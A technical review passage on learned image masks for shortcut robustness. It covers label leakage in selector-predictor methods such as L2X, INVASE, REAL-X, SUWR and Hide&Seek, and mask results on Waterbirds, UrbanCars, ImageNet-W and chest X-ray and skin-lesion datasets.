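L2X and a similar method, INVASE, train the selector and the predictor together on the classification loss, with a limit on how much the mask shows. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution to this kind of training shows at most one feature per image if three conditions hold. The image must determine the label without noise, there must be no more classes than features (here, pixels), and the penalty must rise with every additional visible feature.

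The proof counts masks. With $D$ features, the number of different masks that show at most $n$ of them is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{D}{i}$$

There are $D+1$ masks that show at most one pixel ($n=1$), or 785 for MNIST, so the selector can give each class its own mask. Because the image determines the label, a flexible enough selector can always find the right class, and a predictor that decodes the mask reaches the lowest possible classification loss. Showing more pixels would increase the penalty without reducing this loss, so a solution that shows two or more can't be the best one.

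The problem persists when labels are noisy, because the selector can encode class probabilities in the mask instead of classes. A mask that shows at most two of 784 pixels has 307,721 possible patterns, enough to give the probability of one class in a two-class task to five decimal places.

The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not find. INVASE, for example, selected much the same pixels for every digit. The lemma also doesn't cover all the methods described so far. CIM has no size penalty, and AIM penalises masks that are too small as well as too large, so neither objective pushes the mask towards a single pixel. But both still let the mask encode the label. A 14 × 14 grid with exactly a quarter of its cells visible allows more than $10^{46}$ different masks, and encoding the two Waterbirds classes takes only two.

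### Hiding the feature that decides

Jethani and colleagues describe a second way for information to leak, through features that determine which other features matter. Their example is predicting the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, the best evidence may be a scan of the heart. If the blood test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then hide the result. The predictor can still infer whether troponin was abnormal from which of the two it receives. They show in a second lemma that joint training with a size penalty favours hiding such a feature if each branch uses a different set of features.

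The lake could play the same role as troponin. A selector might show the bird's head when the background is water and its wings when the background is land. Every visible pixel would then belong to the bird, but the predictor could still infer the background from which part was shown.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 features. The sign of the eleventh feature determines which of the others affect the label, so it always matters, but L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%. This didn't reduce their accuracy much. On the first dataset, INVASE was 71.3% accurate, compared with 70.1% for a method that always selected the feature.

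Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (*Hide&Seek*, 2026) extend the argument to any feature that matters only through the range its value falls in, such as above or below zero. They prove that a jointly trained system can hide the feature whenever its value falls in the most common range and still predict equally well. For a feature that is positive half the time, this means hiding it in half the cases. In their experiments, INVASE selected the feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%.

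### Scoring the masked images with another classifier

To detect leakage, Jethani and colleagues train a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on randomly masked images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being visible. Random masks contain no information about the label, so EVAL-X can't learn a code from them. They then use EVAL-X to classify the images that each selector masks. The table gives percentage accuracy on MNIST. REAL-X is their method, described below. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimiser as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

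| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Random guessing would score about 10%, so L2X's visible pixel gives EVAL-X almost no information. Accuracy also fell to near chance on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. It dropped from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for BASE-X. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

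EVAL-X may exaggerate leakage when a mask shows very little. A random mask over 784 pixels shows 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so EVAL-X almost never trains on an image with fewer than 300 visible pixels. A sparser image could score low partly because EVAL-X has almost never trained on images like it. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for every possible subset of features and found only small differences, but they used the data with 11 features.

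### When leakage defeats the mask

Leakage always makes a mask misleading as an explanation. It may also make the system less robust, depending on how the selector inferred the label. If the selector recognised the bird, the final prediction still depends on the bird. But the selector processes the whole image and trains on the same skewed data as an ordinary classifier, so it may well use the lake instead. A system that leaks completely is therefore an ordinary classifier split into two networks, and its mask gives no protection against shortcuts.

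For example, a selector could outline every bird accurately and add one patch of background, on the left of the bird if the scene is water and on the right if it is land. The extra patch would hardly affect any measure of overlap with the true outline, and someone looking through the masks would see well-outlined birds. But if a waterbird appeared on land, the patch would be on the right and the predictor would output "landbird".

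Leakage can create a shortcut that the original data don't contain. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that joint training can make the selected part of an input correlate with the label, even if the two were unrelated in the original data. For example, if a selector showed a patch of sky only in pictures of landbirds, visible sky would predict "landbird".

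Tests on pictures that contradict the shortcut would reveal this kind of failure. The high worst-group accuracy of iFAM, and of AIM with ConvNeXt-tiny, is therefore evidence that their masks pass on little harmful information about the background in those benchmarks. Leakage is a bigger concern when a user has no such pictures and has to judge the system by its masks.

The risk is also lower when the selector trains only on human outlines, as in Aniraj and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Such a selector gets no gradient from the classification loss, so training doesn't reward it for encoding the label. Its mistakes could still depend on the background, for example if it tended to miss the legs of birds standing in water.

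A correct outline also contains information about the label. A duck and a woodpecker have different silhouettes, so a predictor might be able to classify the bird from the mask alone. That isn't a problem for robustness, because the bird's shape is a core feature and its outline stays the same on a different background. The mask is a problem if it changes when only the background does.

### REAL-X: training the predictor on random masks

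REAL-X trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X, on random masks $r$, and trains the selector to work with that predictor:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(r\odot x),y)\big],\qquad \min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(m\odot x),y)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_0\big]$$

Here $m$ is a hard mask drawn from the selector's probabilities $s_\phi(x)$, and $\lVert m\rVert_0$ is the number of visible pixels. The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so the two can't jointly learn to encode the label in the mask. Ideally, the predictor outputs the probability of each class based only on the values of the visible pixels.

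The drawback is that the predictor has to handle any possible mask, and MNIST has $2^{784}$ of them. Senetaire and colleagues add that when a constant replaces the hidden pixels, the ideal predictor has discontinuities that a network can't easily learn. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant that never occurs in the data, though their experiments use zero. When Senetaire and colleagues tried different constants on artificial data, both accuracy and selection got much worse for constants outside the range from −1 to 1.

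The selector can choose favourable evidence even when the predictor is ideal, as a short calculation (not a published finding) shows. Suppose a picture of a bird has ten patches, and each independently suggests the correct one of two classes 60% of the time. A selector that has inferred the label from the whole image can show the predictor one patch that suggests that label. Such a patch exists in $1-0.4^{10}$, or 99.99%, of pictures, so the predictor will almost always give the selector's answer, although a randomly chosen patch would be right only 60% of the time.

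If the selector inferred the label from the lake and passed it to the classifier through the mask, the prediction would depend on the lake even though only the bird was visible. A selector trained only on the classification loss would be more likely to leave the lake visible, so this problem is more likely when another part of the training keeps the background out of the mask, as iFAM's part-shaping losses do.

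Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, found that REAL-X does leak. On a small problem with ten binary features, they approximated the lowest error that a selector can reach without leakage for each average number of visible features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all had lower errors. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, which is impossible from their values alone.

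### Selecting without looking at what stays hidden

Oosterhuis and colleagues define label leakage precisely. If $S$ is the set of visible features and $x_S$ their values, a selector has no label leakage when

$$p(y\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S)$$

Once you know the visible values, learning that the selector chose them should give you no more information about the label. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) also defines the problem through conditional dependence. Oosterhuis and colleagues add a similar condition for the values of hidden features. They prove that a selector satisfies both conditions exactly when the probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values in that set.

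Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets this requirement by revealing the image in steps, starting with every pixel hidden. At each step, the selector uses only the visible pixels to decide whether to stop and which pixels to show next, and it can't hide a pixel once it has shown it. Since the selector never sees a pixel that stays hidden, its choices can't encode that pixel's value.

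The guarantee didn't reduce accuracy in their experiments. On an artificial dataset like those of Jethani and colleagues, SUWR scored 0.810 on the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other methods scored between 0.748 and 0.792, and a predictor that received exactly the relevant features scored 0.818. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage makes the other methods overfit. The only images they tested were MNIST digits and small pictures of clothing in the same format.

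Photographs would be harder for SUWR. It has to make its first choice without seeing the image, using the same probabilities every time, and then run the selector again at every step. Revealing a bird that covers 60 patches, one patch at a time, would take about 60 runs. SUWR also can't use the surroundings to find the bird without showing them to the predictor, so if it uses a lake to locate a duck, the lake stays visible.

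By this definition, even an accurate segmentation mask leaks. To exclude the patch next to a wingtip, a segmentation network has to use the patch's pixels to determine that it contains no wing, so the mask depends on a hidden value. The condition is therefore stricter than robustness requires. It also doesn't prevent shortcuts, because SUWR could reveal the water first and classify the bird from that, although a user could notice the water in the mask.

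### Using a fixed predictor

A simpler option is to use a fixed predictor that was already trained on something else, so that the selector and predictor can't learn a code together. This also avoids *interlocking*, another fault of joint training. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* describes how the predictor overfits to the features it receives, which encourages the selector to keep showing them even when others would be better.

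But a selector can still choose favourable evidence when the predictor is fixed. In an extreme example, Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to choose a crop. This label rule beat the entropy rule on all four benchmarks, although CLIP never trained with it. A fixed predictor may also misclassify masked images simply because it never trained on any.

### Hide&Seek: replacing hidden pixels with random values

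Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but change what the predictor receives in place of hidden features. Like InfoGating, Hide&Seek uses a soft mask to mix each feature with a random value. But its random values are independent draws from the values each feature takes in the data, so no special value marks a feature as hidden. The size penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time.

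In the tests with a feature whose sign determines which other features matter, Hide&Seek selected that feature in 100% of cases in the median run, and in more than 99.4% of cases on average when the features were strongly correlated. Hide&Seek took about 5 seconds to train and test, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. REAL-X also selected the feature every time, and Ellinson and colleagues list it as free of leakage. Their listing conflicts with Oosterhuis and colleagues' result, probably because this test detects only one kind of leakage.

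Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible with a hard mask and replacements drawn from the correct distribution given the visible features, because the predictor's inputs would then have the same distribution as the original data. However, their proof treats the set of hidden features as fixed, while a selector chooses a different set for each image. They acknowledge that the set depends on the image in the appendix, when discussing another way to draw replacements, but don't account for this in the proof.

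The difference matters, as another short calculation shows. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one pixel is also 0 or 1 at random, independently of the label. The selector always hides the rest of the image. It shows this pixel if it matches the label and hides it otherwise, in which case a random value replaces it. The pixel that reaches the predictor matches the label with probability

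$$0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$$

although the original matched it only half the time. The predictor's inputs still have the same distribution as the original images, but they now reveal something about the label. With nine such pixels, a majority vote would be right 95% of the time. The same argument applies to Senetaire and colleagues' method of filling the hidden region with plausible pixels. It doesn't show that training would find such a code, and Ellinson and colleagues' experiments show no sign of one.

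Photographs may pose a more practical problem because Hide&Seek draws each replacement value independently. A hidden region would look like noise, and a convolutional network could probably recognise its outline. Ellinson and colleagues tested artificial data, credit records, gene measurements and MNIST digits, but not photographs or shortcuts.

### Checks for a trained system

The most direct check is to train a new classifier on the masks alone, without pixel values, and compare it with one trained on true outlines. If the classifier trained on the selector's masks is much more accurate, the masks probably contain a code for the label. Pictures that contradict the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, are especially informative. If the new classifier labels these as landbirds, the masks are passing on information about the background.

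Scoring the masked images with an independent classifier, as EVAL-X does, tests whether the visible pixels contain enough evidence. For photographs, that classifier should be trained on masks that hide whole patches and vary widely in size, so that the selector's masks resemble those it was trained on. This test won't detect favourable selection of evidence. Retraining a classifier on the selector's own masked images isn't a reliable check either. Jethani and colleagues point out that the new classifier can also learn how the masks encode the label.

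A researcher can test the mask's effect directly with composite pictures. They place the same bird on water and on land, compute a mask for each picture, then apply the two masks, one at a time, to the same picture. If the prediction changes, the difference between the masks caused the change. That difference might be a code or an ordinary segmentation error, but in both cases the background has affected the prediction through the mask.

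For a related check, Senetaire and colleagues built a dataset in which each image contains a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing, in random order, and the digit determines the label. If a selector shows pixels from the clothing and the prediction is still right, the predictor must be getting information from the mask. With about 10% of the pixels visible, their method selected fewer clothing pixels than REAL-X or joint training with black filling. Chew and Wang's Dominoes would be a harder test because its irrelevant half correlates with the label, while the clothing here is unrelated to it.

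A limited search found no published use of these checks on masks built for robustness. The closest test it found is in *Inference Dynamics*, which shrinks, enlarges, shifts and otherwise corrupts the Waterbirds masks to see how much the results depend on the masks' accuracy. Those masks come from annotations instead of a trained selector, so the test measures tolerance to mask errors and can't detect leakage.

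## Do the gains hold outside the benchmarks?

Even a mask that leaks nothing removes only what lies outside the visible region. Masks therefore work best when the shortcut is in the background, as it is in most of the tests described so far, which often paste an object onto a new scene. Other images have shortcuts on the object itself, and many have more than one shortcut.

### Shortcuts that cover the object

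Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, describe a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre. To test whether classifiers use the watermark to recognise cartons, the researchers added a transparent one to every picture in ImageNet's validation set to create ImageNet-W. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

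A mask can't separate a transparent watermark from the object beneath it. If $x$ is the original pixel and the watermark $w$ has opacity $a$, masking gives

$$m\,[(1-a)x+aw]=(1-a)\,mx+a\,mw$$

so the weight $m$ dims the object and the watermark equally. A very fine mask could drop only the pixels under the characters, but that would leave character-shaped holes. Li and colleagues found that the watermark affected models even when its text differed from the training text, so the holes might have the same effect.

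Learned masks were not tested on ImageNet-W. The nearest evidence comes from Müller and colleagues' lens, which recovered much less of the lost accuracy when the shortcut was a watermark across the whole picture than when it was a small logo.

ImageNet-W probably exaggerates the effect of the carton shortcut, though. The ResNet-50's average predicted probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the 26.7-point drop in accuracy may come from the characters obscuring the object.

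Cutting out an object also leaves its texture unchanged. Li and colleagues measured reliance on texture with Stylized ImageNet, in which the pictures keep their shapes but have the textures of paintings. A ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer lost 69.4 points of accuracy on these pictures. Training the last layer with varied backgrounds, which requires separating objects from backgrounds, reduced the drop only to 68.4 points. Similarly, when the misleading colour was in the digits themselves, Chew and Wang's attention weights gave no clear advantage over retraining the last layer.

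Masks can help when the shortcut only partly overlaps with the features the task needs. On CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour and the shortcut is gender, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy by about 31 points, even though the hair itself still gives some indication of gender.

In one medical example, the outline of the object was itself a shortcut. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. Clinicians compare the size of the hollow at the centre of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the whole disc. The size of the disc alone doesn't indicate glaucoma.

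A classifier that received only the disc reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for one that received the whole photograph (0.5 is guessing). The researchers then enlarged the visible region slightly, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, and the AUC rose to 1.0. The classifier had apparently learned to treat a large visible region as a sign of disease. The enlarged region also shows some tissue around the disc, which could contribute to the effect. But even an accurate mask reveals the disc's size if it follows the disc's outline.

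### Several shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to have two planted shortcuts, whereas Waterbirds has one. Each picture shows a car in the centre, an urban or rural background, and another object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the other object each independently match the label 95% of the time, so both contradict it in only 0.25% of pictures.

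The next table gives accuracy on pictures from the same distribution as the training set, followed by the change in percentage points when one or both cues contradict the label. All the methods use a ResNet-50. "Robust optimisation" is distributionally robust optimisation, trained with labels for the background, the other object or both.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Background contradicts | Other object contradicts | Both contradict |
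|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Robust optimisation, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Robust optimisation, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Robust optimisation, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Chang and colleagues' pictures | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Training against the background shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other object, and training against the other object doubled the loss from the background. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

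A simple calculation, not a published finding, suggests why this happens. It assumes a classifier that hasn't yet learned to recognise the cars and uses only the two shortcuts, the background and the other object. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.083 nats with both shortcuts and 0.199 nats with the background alone, so using the other object lowers the loss by about 0.115 nats. If a mask hides the background, the loss is 0.693 nats when the classifier guesses and 0.199 nats when it uses the other object. Using the object now lowers the loss by 0.495 nats, more than four times as much as before.

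A mask that shows only the car avoids this problem by hiding both cues. That may be why OCCAM and Chew and Wang's method both improved accuracy on UrbanCars. Both methods also had outside information about what was relevant. OCCAM got it from a segmentation model, and Chew and Wang's method got it from a balanced dataset. A selector trained on the classification loss lacks this information and could keep the fire hydrant while hiding the street.

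Methods that remove one cue at a time are more vulnerable, and this is made worse because networks learn some cues before others. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, the ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the other object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to the pictures that an early network misclassifies, so its weakness depended on when that network's training stopped. Stopping after one pass reduced the background loss to 8.1 points but raised the object loss to 13.3. Stopping after two passes gave a background loss of 23.3 points and an object loss of 5.3. MaskTune's heatmaps also depend on what a first network has learned, so a single round of masking could miss one of the cues, as it did with two planted patches.

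Li and colleagues classify Chang and colleagues' method as making the background shortcut worse, but the change is only 0.7 points. When both cues contradicted the label, the method's accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 28.4% for ERM.

Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture. A small classifier estimates which alteration a test picture most resembles, and the system weights the final layers accordingly. The method doesn't need a shortcut label for each picture, but the developer has to know which shortcuts exist.

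The evidence that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars, which is an artificial dataset. On ImageNet, training with varied backgrounds narrowed the background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points, while the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures. Over all 1,000 classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark shrank slightly, from 25.4 to 25.0 points. The researchers also retrained only the last layer, which limits how much any method could change.

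### How much the pretrained network contributes

*Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the iFAM paper, includes results for several networks without masks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for Waterbirds and MetaShift, and ordinary accuracy for Waterbird200. The iFAM ranges cover different numbers of parts.

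| Network | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Waterbird200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 63.7 | 62.1 | – |
| Vision transformer, ordinary training | 80.7 | 62.5 | – |
| DINOv2 transformer, frozen | 88.5 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
| DINOv2 transformer, fine-tuned | 95.8 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| iFAM | 95.8–97.0 | 78.8–88.6 | 86.1–86.2 |

On Waterbirds, replacing the ResNet-50 with a fine-tuned DINOv2 transformer adds 32.1 points, and iFAM's mask adds at most another 1.2. With a single part, iFAM scores the same as the unmasked transformer. Even early masks made from the true outlines reached only 97.2%, so a mask can add very little on Waterbirds with this network. A new method that scores 96% there may have added very little to that score.

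The mask matters much more on Waterbird200, where iFAM is 17.8 points ahead of the fine-tuned transformer and 9.6 ahead of the frozen one. Fine-tuning helped on Waterbirds but hurt on Waterbird200. This may be because the Waterbirds training set contains birds on the wrong background, which can teach the network to ignore the scene. The training photographs for Waterbird200 are unaltered, so fine-tuning can strengthen any link between a species and its habitat.

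MetaShift falls in between. Most versions of iFAM beat the fine-tuned transformer by about ten points, but the version with eight parts beats it by only two.

This paper's results also help resolve a doubt about whether iFAM's ablation on MetaShift compares the right runs. In them, PDiscoFormer, the late-masking model on which iFAM builds, scores 75.5% with four parts and 83.6% with eight. The ablation therefore probably does compare the right runs, and the second stage does add 13.1 points with four parts. But with eight parts, iFAM scores only 78.8%, so the early mask seems to have lowered the score. The comparison of test-time interventions apparently mislabelled PDiscoFormer's four-part result as its eight-part result, which makes the comparison weaker evidence about information leaking through receptive fields.

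On ImageNet-9, DINOv2 pretraining doesn't explain iFAM's advantage. iFAM had a background gap of 2.4 points, while the unmasked DINOv2 transformer had a gap of 6.0, larger than the 4.6 of a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet. Li and colleagues also found that more pretraining data can widen the gap. A transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures had a gap of 10.4 points when they trained only its last layer, compared with 5.4 for ordinary ImageNet training. But the gap was 4.4 when they fine-tuned the whole model.

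Other methods can also narrow this gap. Combining Last Layer Ensemble with a masked autoencoder (a network pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches) gave a gap of 3.7 points for a transformer of iFAM's size and 2.8 points for a larger one.

The method of training affects reliance on the surroundings even when the architecture stays the same, as Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found on ImageNet. They measure that reliance by removing one token at a time from a vision transformer's input. If $\hat y$ is the probability of the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ the probability without token $k$, the token's influence is $\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}$. Their average index compares the tokens outside the object's bounding box with those inside:

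$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\text{mean of }\Delta_k\text{ outside the box}}{\text{mean of }\Delta_k\text{ inside the box}}$$

A value above 1 means that the surroundings affect the prediction more per token than the object does. This test uses unaltered photographs, so it avoids the traces of pasting that complicate Waterbird200. It could still miss reliance on a lake that covers a hundred tokens, because when one patch of water is removed, the rest provides the same information. It also can't detect a shortcut inside the box.

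### Tuning and independent tests

Many of the published gains, including those of CIM and background swapping, depend on validation data with group labels, which a user may not have. Li and colleagues also used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training each method on UrbanCars. This treats the compared methods alike, but their scores may be higher than someone could achieve without knowing the shortcut.

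The number of parts in iFAM raises the same problem. On MetaShift, the best choice is almost ten points better than the worst. Average accuracy is only a limited guide to the best number, since it is highest with two parts (89.1%), while worst-group accuracy is highest with four.

Other researchers have tested some mask-based methods. Two groups ran Chang and colleagues' method. Roder and Schweighofer found a gain of 10.8 points over ERM on Waterbirds, and the UrbanCars results above also show a large improvement. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* reran MaskTune, choosing thresholds separately for each task. These tests show that other researchers can make the methods work, though not necessarily with the original settings.

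A paper's results table may repeat a method's published score rather than test the method again. Aniraj and colleagues list MaskTune at 86.4% on Waterbirds, the same number as in the MaskTune paper. That score comes from a corrected version of the dataset, on which ordinary training already reached 80.8%. Listing it beside a ResNet-50 baseline of 63.7% makes MaskTune's gain look about four times as large as the gain its developers measured.

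### Chest X-rays with drainage tubes

Medical images are a harder test because nobody planted the shortcuts in them. In SIIM-ACR, a set of chest X-rays, the task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, so many of the positive X-rays show a tube. A classifier that relies on tubes detects patients already being treated and can miss those who still need treatment.

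Aniraj and colleagues report the average AUC and the AUC on a selected subset without tubes, both on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. RAD-DINO is a vision transformer pretrained on medical images, and iFAM and PDiscoFormer build on it here. GEORGE, which doesn't use masks, clusters the training images to find hidden groups and then trains the model to do better on the group where it performs worst.

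| Method | Average AUC | AUC without tubes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 90.9 | 45.5 |
| RAD-DINO transformer | 92.6 | 54.3 |
| PDiscoFormer (late mask) | 92.6 | 48.1 |
| GEORGE | 92.0 | 63.4 |
| iFAM | 92.1 | 65.9 |
| iFAM with both interventions | 91.1 | 69.0 |
| Trained with bounding boxes | 92.4 | 72.0 |
| Trained with segmentation labels | 93.3 | 82.0 |

The ResNet-50's overall score of 90.9 hides its failure on images without tubes, where it ranks a collapsed lung below a healthy one slightly more often than above it. iFAM improves on its own pretrained network by 11.6 points, so the gain doesn't come from pretraining alone. But iFAM is only 2.5 points ahead of GEORGE, which scores 63.4 with an ordinary ResNet-50.

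Even with the interventions, iFAM remains 13 points behind the model trained with segmentation labels. The tube has to reach the space where the air has collected, so it is often close to the evidence, and a region that shows the collapsed lung may also show the tube. This could also explain why bounding boxes helped less than the more precise segmentation labels.

The interventions required some knowledge of the shortcut. One of iFAM's eight parts covered the centre of the chest, where tubes are common and pneumothorax is rare. Removing it raised the AUC without tubes from 65.9 to 67.3 but lowered the average from 92.1 to 90.6. Keeping the part would therefore have looked better on a validation set with the usual share of tubes. For this dataset, the developers also had to switch off iFAM's assumption that the background is more likely to appear at the edges of the image, because a pneumothorax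 can appear there too.

### Diagnosis without the lesion or the lungs

Some medical classifiers work surprisingly well when the relevant part of the image is missing. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested this on skin lesion photographs. They blacked out the lesion, then a box around it, and finally a box of at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, about 70% of the picture. They trained and tested a new network on each version, using 872 photographs from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive.

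AUC fell at each step but stayed well above chance. Even with the largest boxes, AUC exceeded 67%, the level that 157 dermatologists achieved in an earlier study. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained on ISIC and tested on the atlas. They suspect that traces of how the photographs were taken, such as rulers, ink marks and dark corners, reveal the diagnosis.

The comparison with dermatologists is less striking than it sounds, and chance is a better baseline. The doctors judged 100 photographs from ISIC, while the atlas contains many textbook examples. A simple clinical checklist reached an AUC of 91.7% on the atlas. The largest lesions also still had larger black boxes, because Bissoto and colleagues did not resize boxes that were already larger than the minimum. This may have given a clue to the diagnosis, since melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions.

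Their experiments also show that a mask that works can reduce accuracy on an ordinary test. A network that received only the regions specialists had marked as clinically relevant did worse than one that received only the healthy skin around the lesion. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) extended this work and found that networks trained with masks that preserved the lesion's shape were no more accurate than networks that never received the lesion. If the training and test data both contain strong shortcuts, a mask that removes them will usually lower the score.

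Sourget and colleagues found the same problem in 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They trained networks to detect five conditions after blacking out a box around the lungs. The AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia, the lowest of the five. A model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the remaining pixels contained more than those three facts. A radiology resident who examined images without the lungs found only 2 of 35 cases.

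The networks trained on whole images also did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. Some of this could reflect real signs of disease, because the lung masks exclude the heart, which must be visible to detect an enlarged heart, and effusion can extend beyond the mask. When the researchers gradually enlarged the visible area around the lungs, performance approached that on whole images. A mask that is too tight can therefore remove medical evidence along with the shortcuts.

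Some shortcuts in these images had a visible cause. For example, heatmaps showed that a network used pacemakers as well as the heart to detect an enlarged heart. Others, at the edges of the image, had no apparent explanation. Sourget and colleagues add that a scanner may leave characteristic noise across the whole image. A mask couldn't remove this shortcut, because the noise would also cover the lungs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such shortcuts *sampling-induced* because they come from how people collected the data, unlike the tendency of waterbirds to live near water, which exists in nature.

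### Images from another hospital

If masks remove shortcuts specific to one hospital, they should help most on images from another. Sourget and colleagues tested their PadChest networks on 22,004 images from ChestX-ray14, a different collection. The table gives the mean AUC by the part of the image each network was trained on.

| Condition | Whole image | Box around lungs | Lungs only | Outside the box only |
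|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Effusion | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The networks that received only the area outside the box did badly, which fits the idea that their cues were specific to PadChest. But limiting a network to the lungs lowered its AUC for four of the five conditions. For the fifth, pneumothorax, where drainage tubes are a known shortcut, the lungs-only networks did significantly better than those trained on whole images.

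These results don't settle whether a mask would help at a new hospital, because the researchers tested every network on whole images. A network trained on lungs surrounded by black then had to process shoulders, text and edges for the first time. In Aniraj and colleagues' 2023 experiments on birds, a convolutional network also gained very little from masks used only in training. A fairer test would mask the new hospital's images as well. Testing on the tube-free X-rays in SIIM-ACR can't replace that test, because they come from the same dataset as the training images.

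*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes one method designed to work on whole images at test time. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and assigns each pixel a share of it. During training, the method penalises the share that falls on the background. As with the gradient penalties described earlier, a cleaner heatmap mainly shows that the penalty worked, so accuracy at another hospital would be more informative.

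*Attention Consistent Longitudinal Medical Visual Question Answering Guided by Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses a learned mask in a system that answers questions about medical images. The mask adapts to each image and usually highlights the lesion, but some areas outside the anatomy remain visible. The researchers acknowledge that the model may use these areas as a shortcut, and that their effect could differ on other data.

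### What each method's tests cover

The experiments described here used research datasets, simulations or, for AFP, a real robot arm in set tasks. None tested a learned mask over time in everyday use, where cameras, scanners and users change. For each method, the table lists the main kinds of shift tested and any tests by other groups. "Not established" means it is unclear whether another group has tested the method.

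| Method | Shifts tested | Tested by another group |
|---|---|---|
| CIM | New backgrounds; gender in portraits; new image collections | Apparently not |
| AIM | New backgrounds; off-centre birds | Not established |
| InfoGating and MaDi | Moving backgrounds in simulated control tasks | Not established |
| Minderer and colleagues' lens | Planted arrows and colour shifts; new recognition tasks | Müller and colleagues adapted the idea |
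| Müller and colleagues' lens | Planted dots, logos and watermarks; text in X-rays, judged by heatmaps | Not established |
| MaskTune | Planted patches; new backgrounds; gender in portraits | Yes, in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* |
| OCCAM | New backgrounds and settings; two shortcuts in UrbanCars | Not established |
| Chang and colleagues' pictures | New backgrounds | Yes, by Roder and Schweighofer and by Li and colleagues, who added a second shortcut |
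| Background swapping | New backgrounds | Not established |
| R4 | Corner patches; coloured patches in skin photographs; microscope images of leaves | Not established |
| AFP | Unfamiliar objects around simulated and real robots | Not established |
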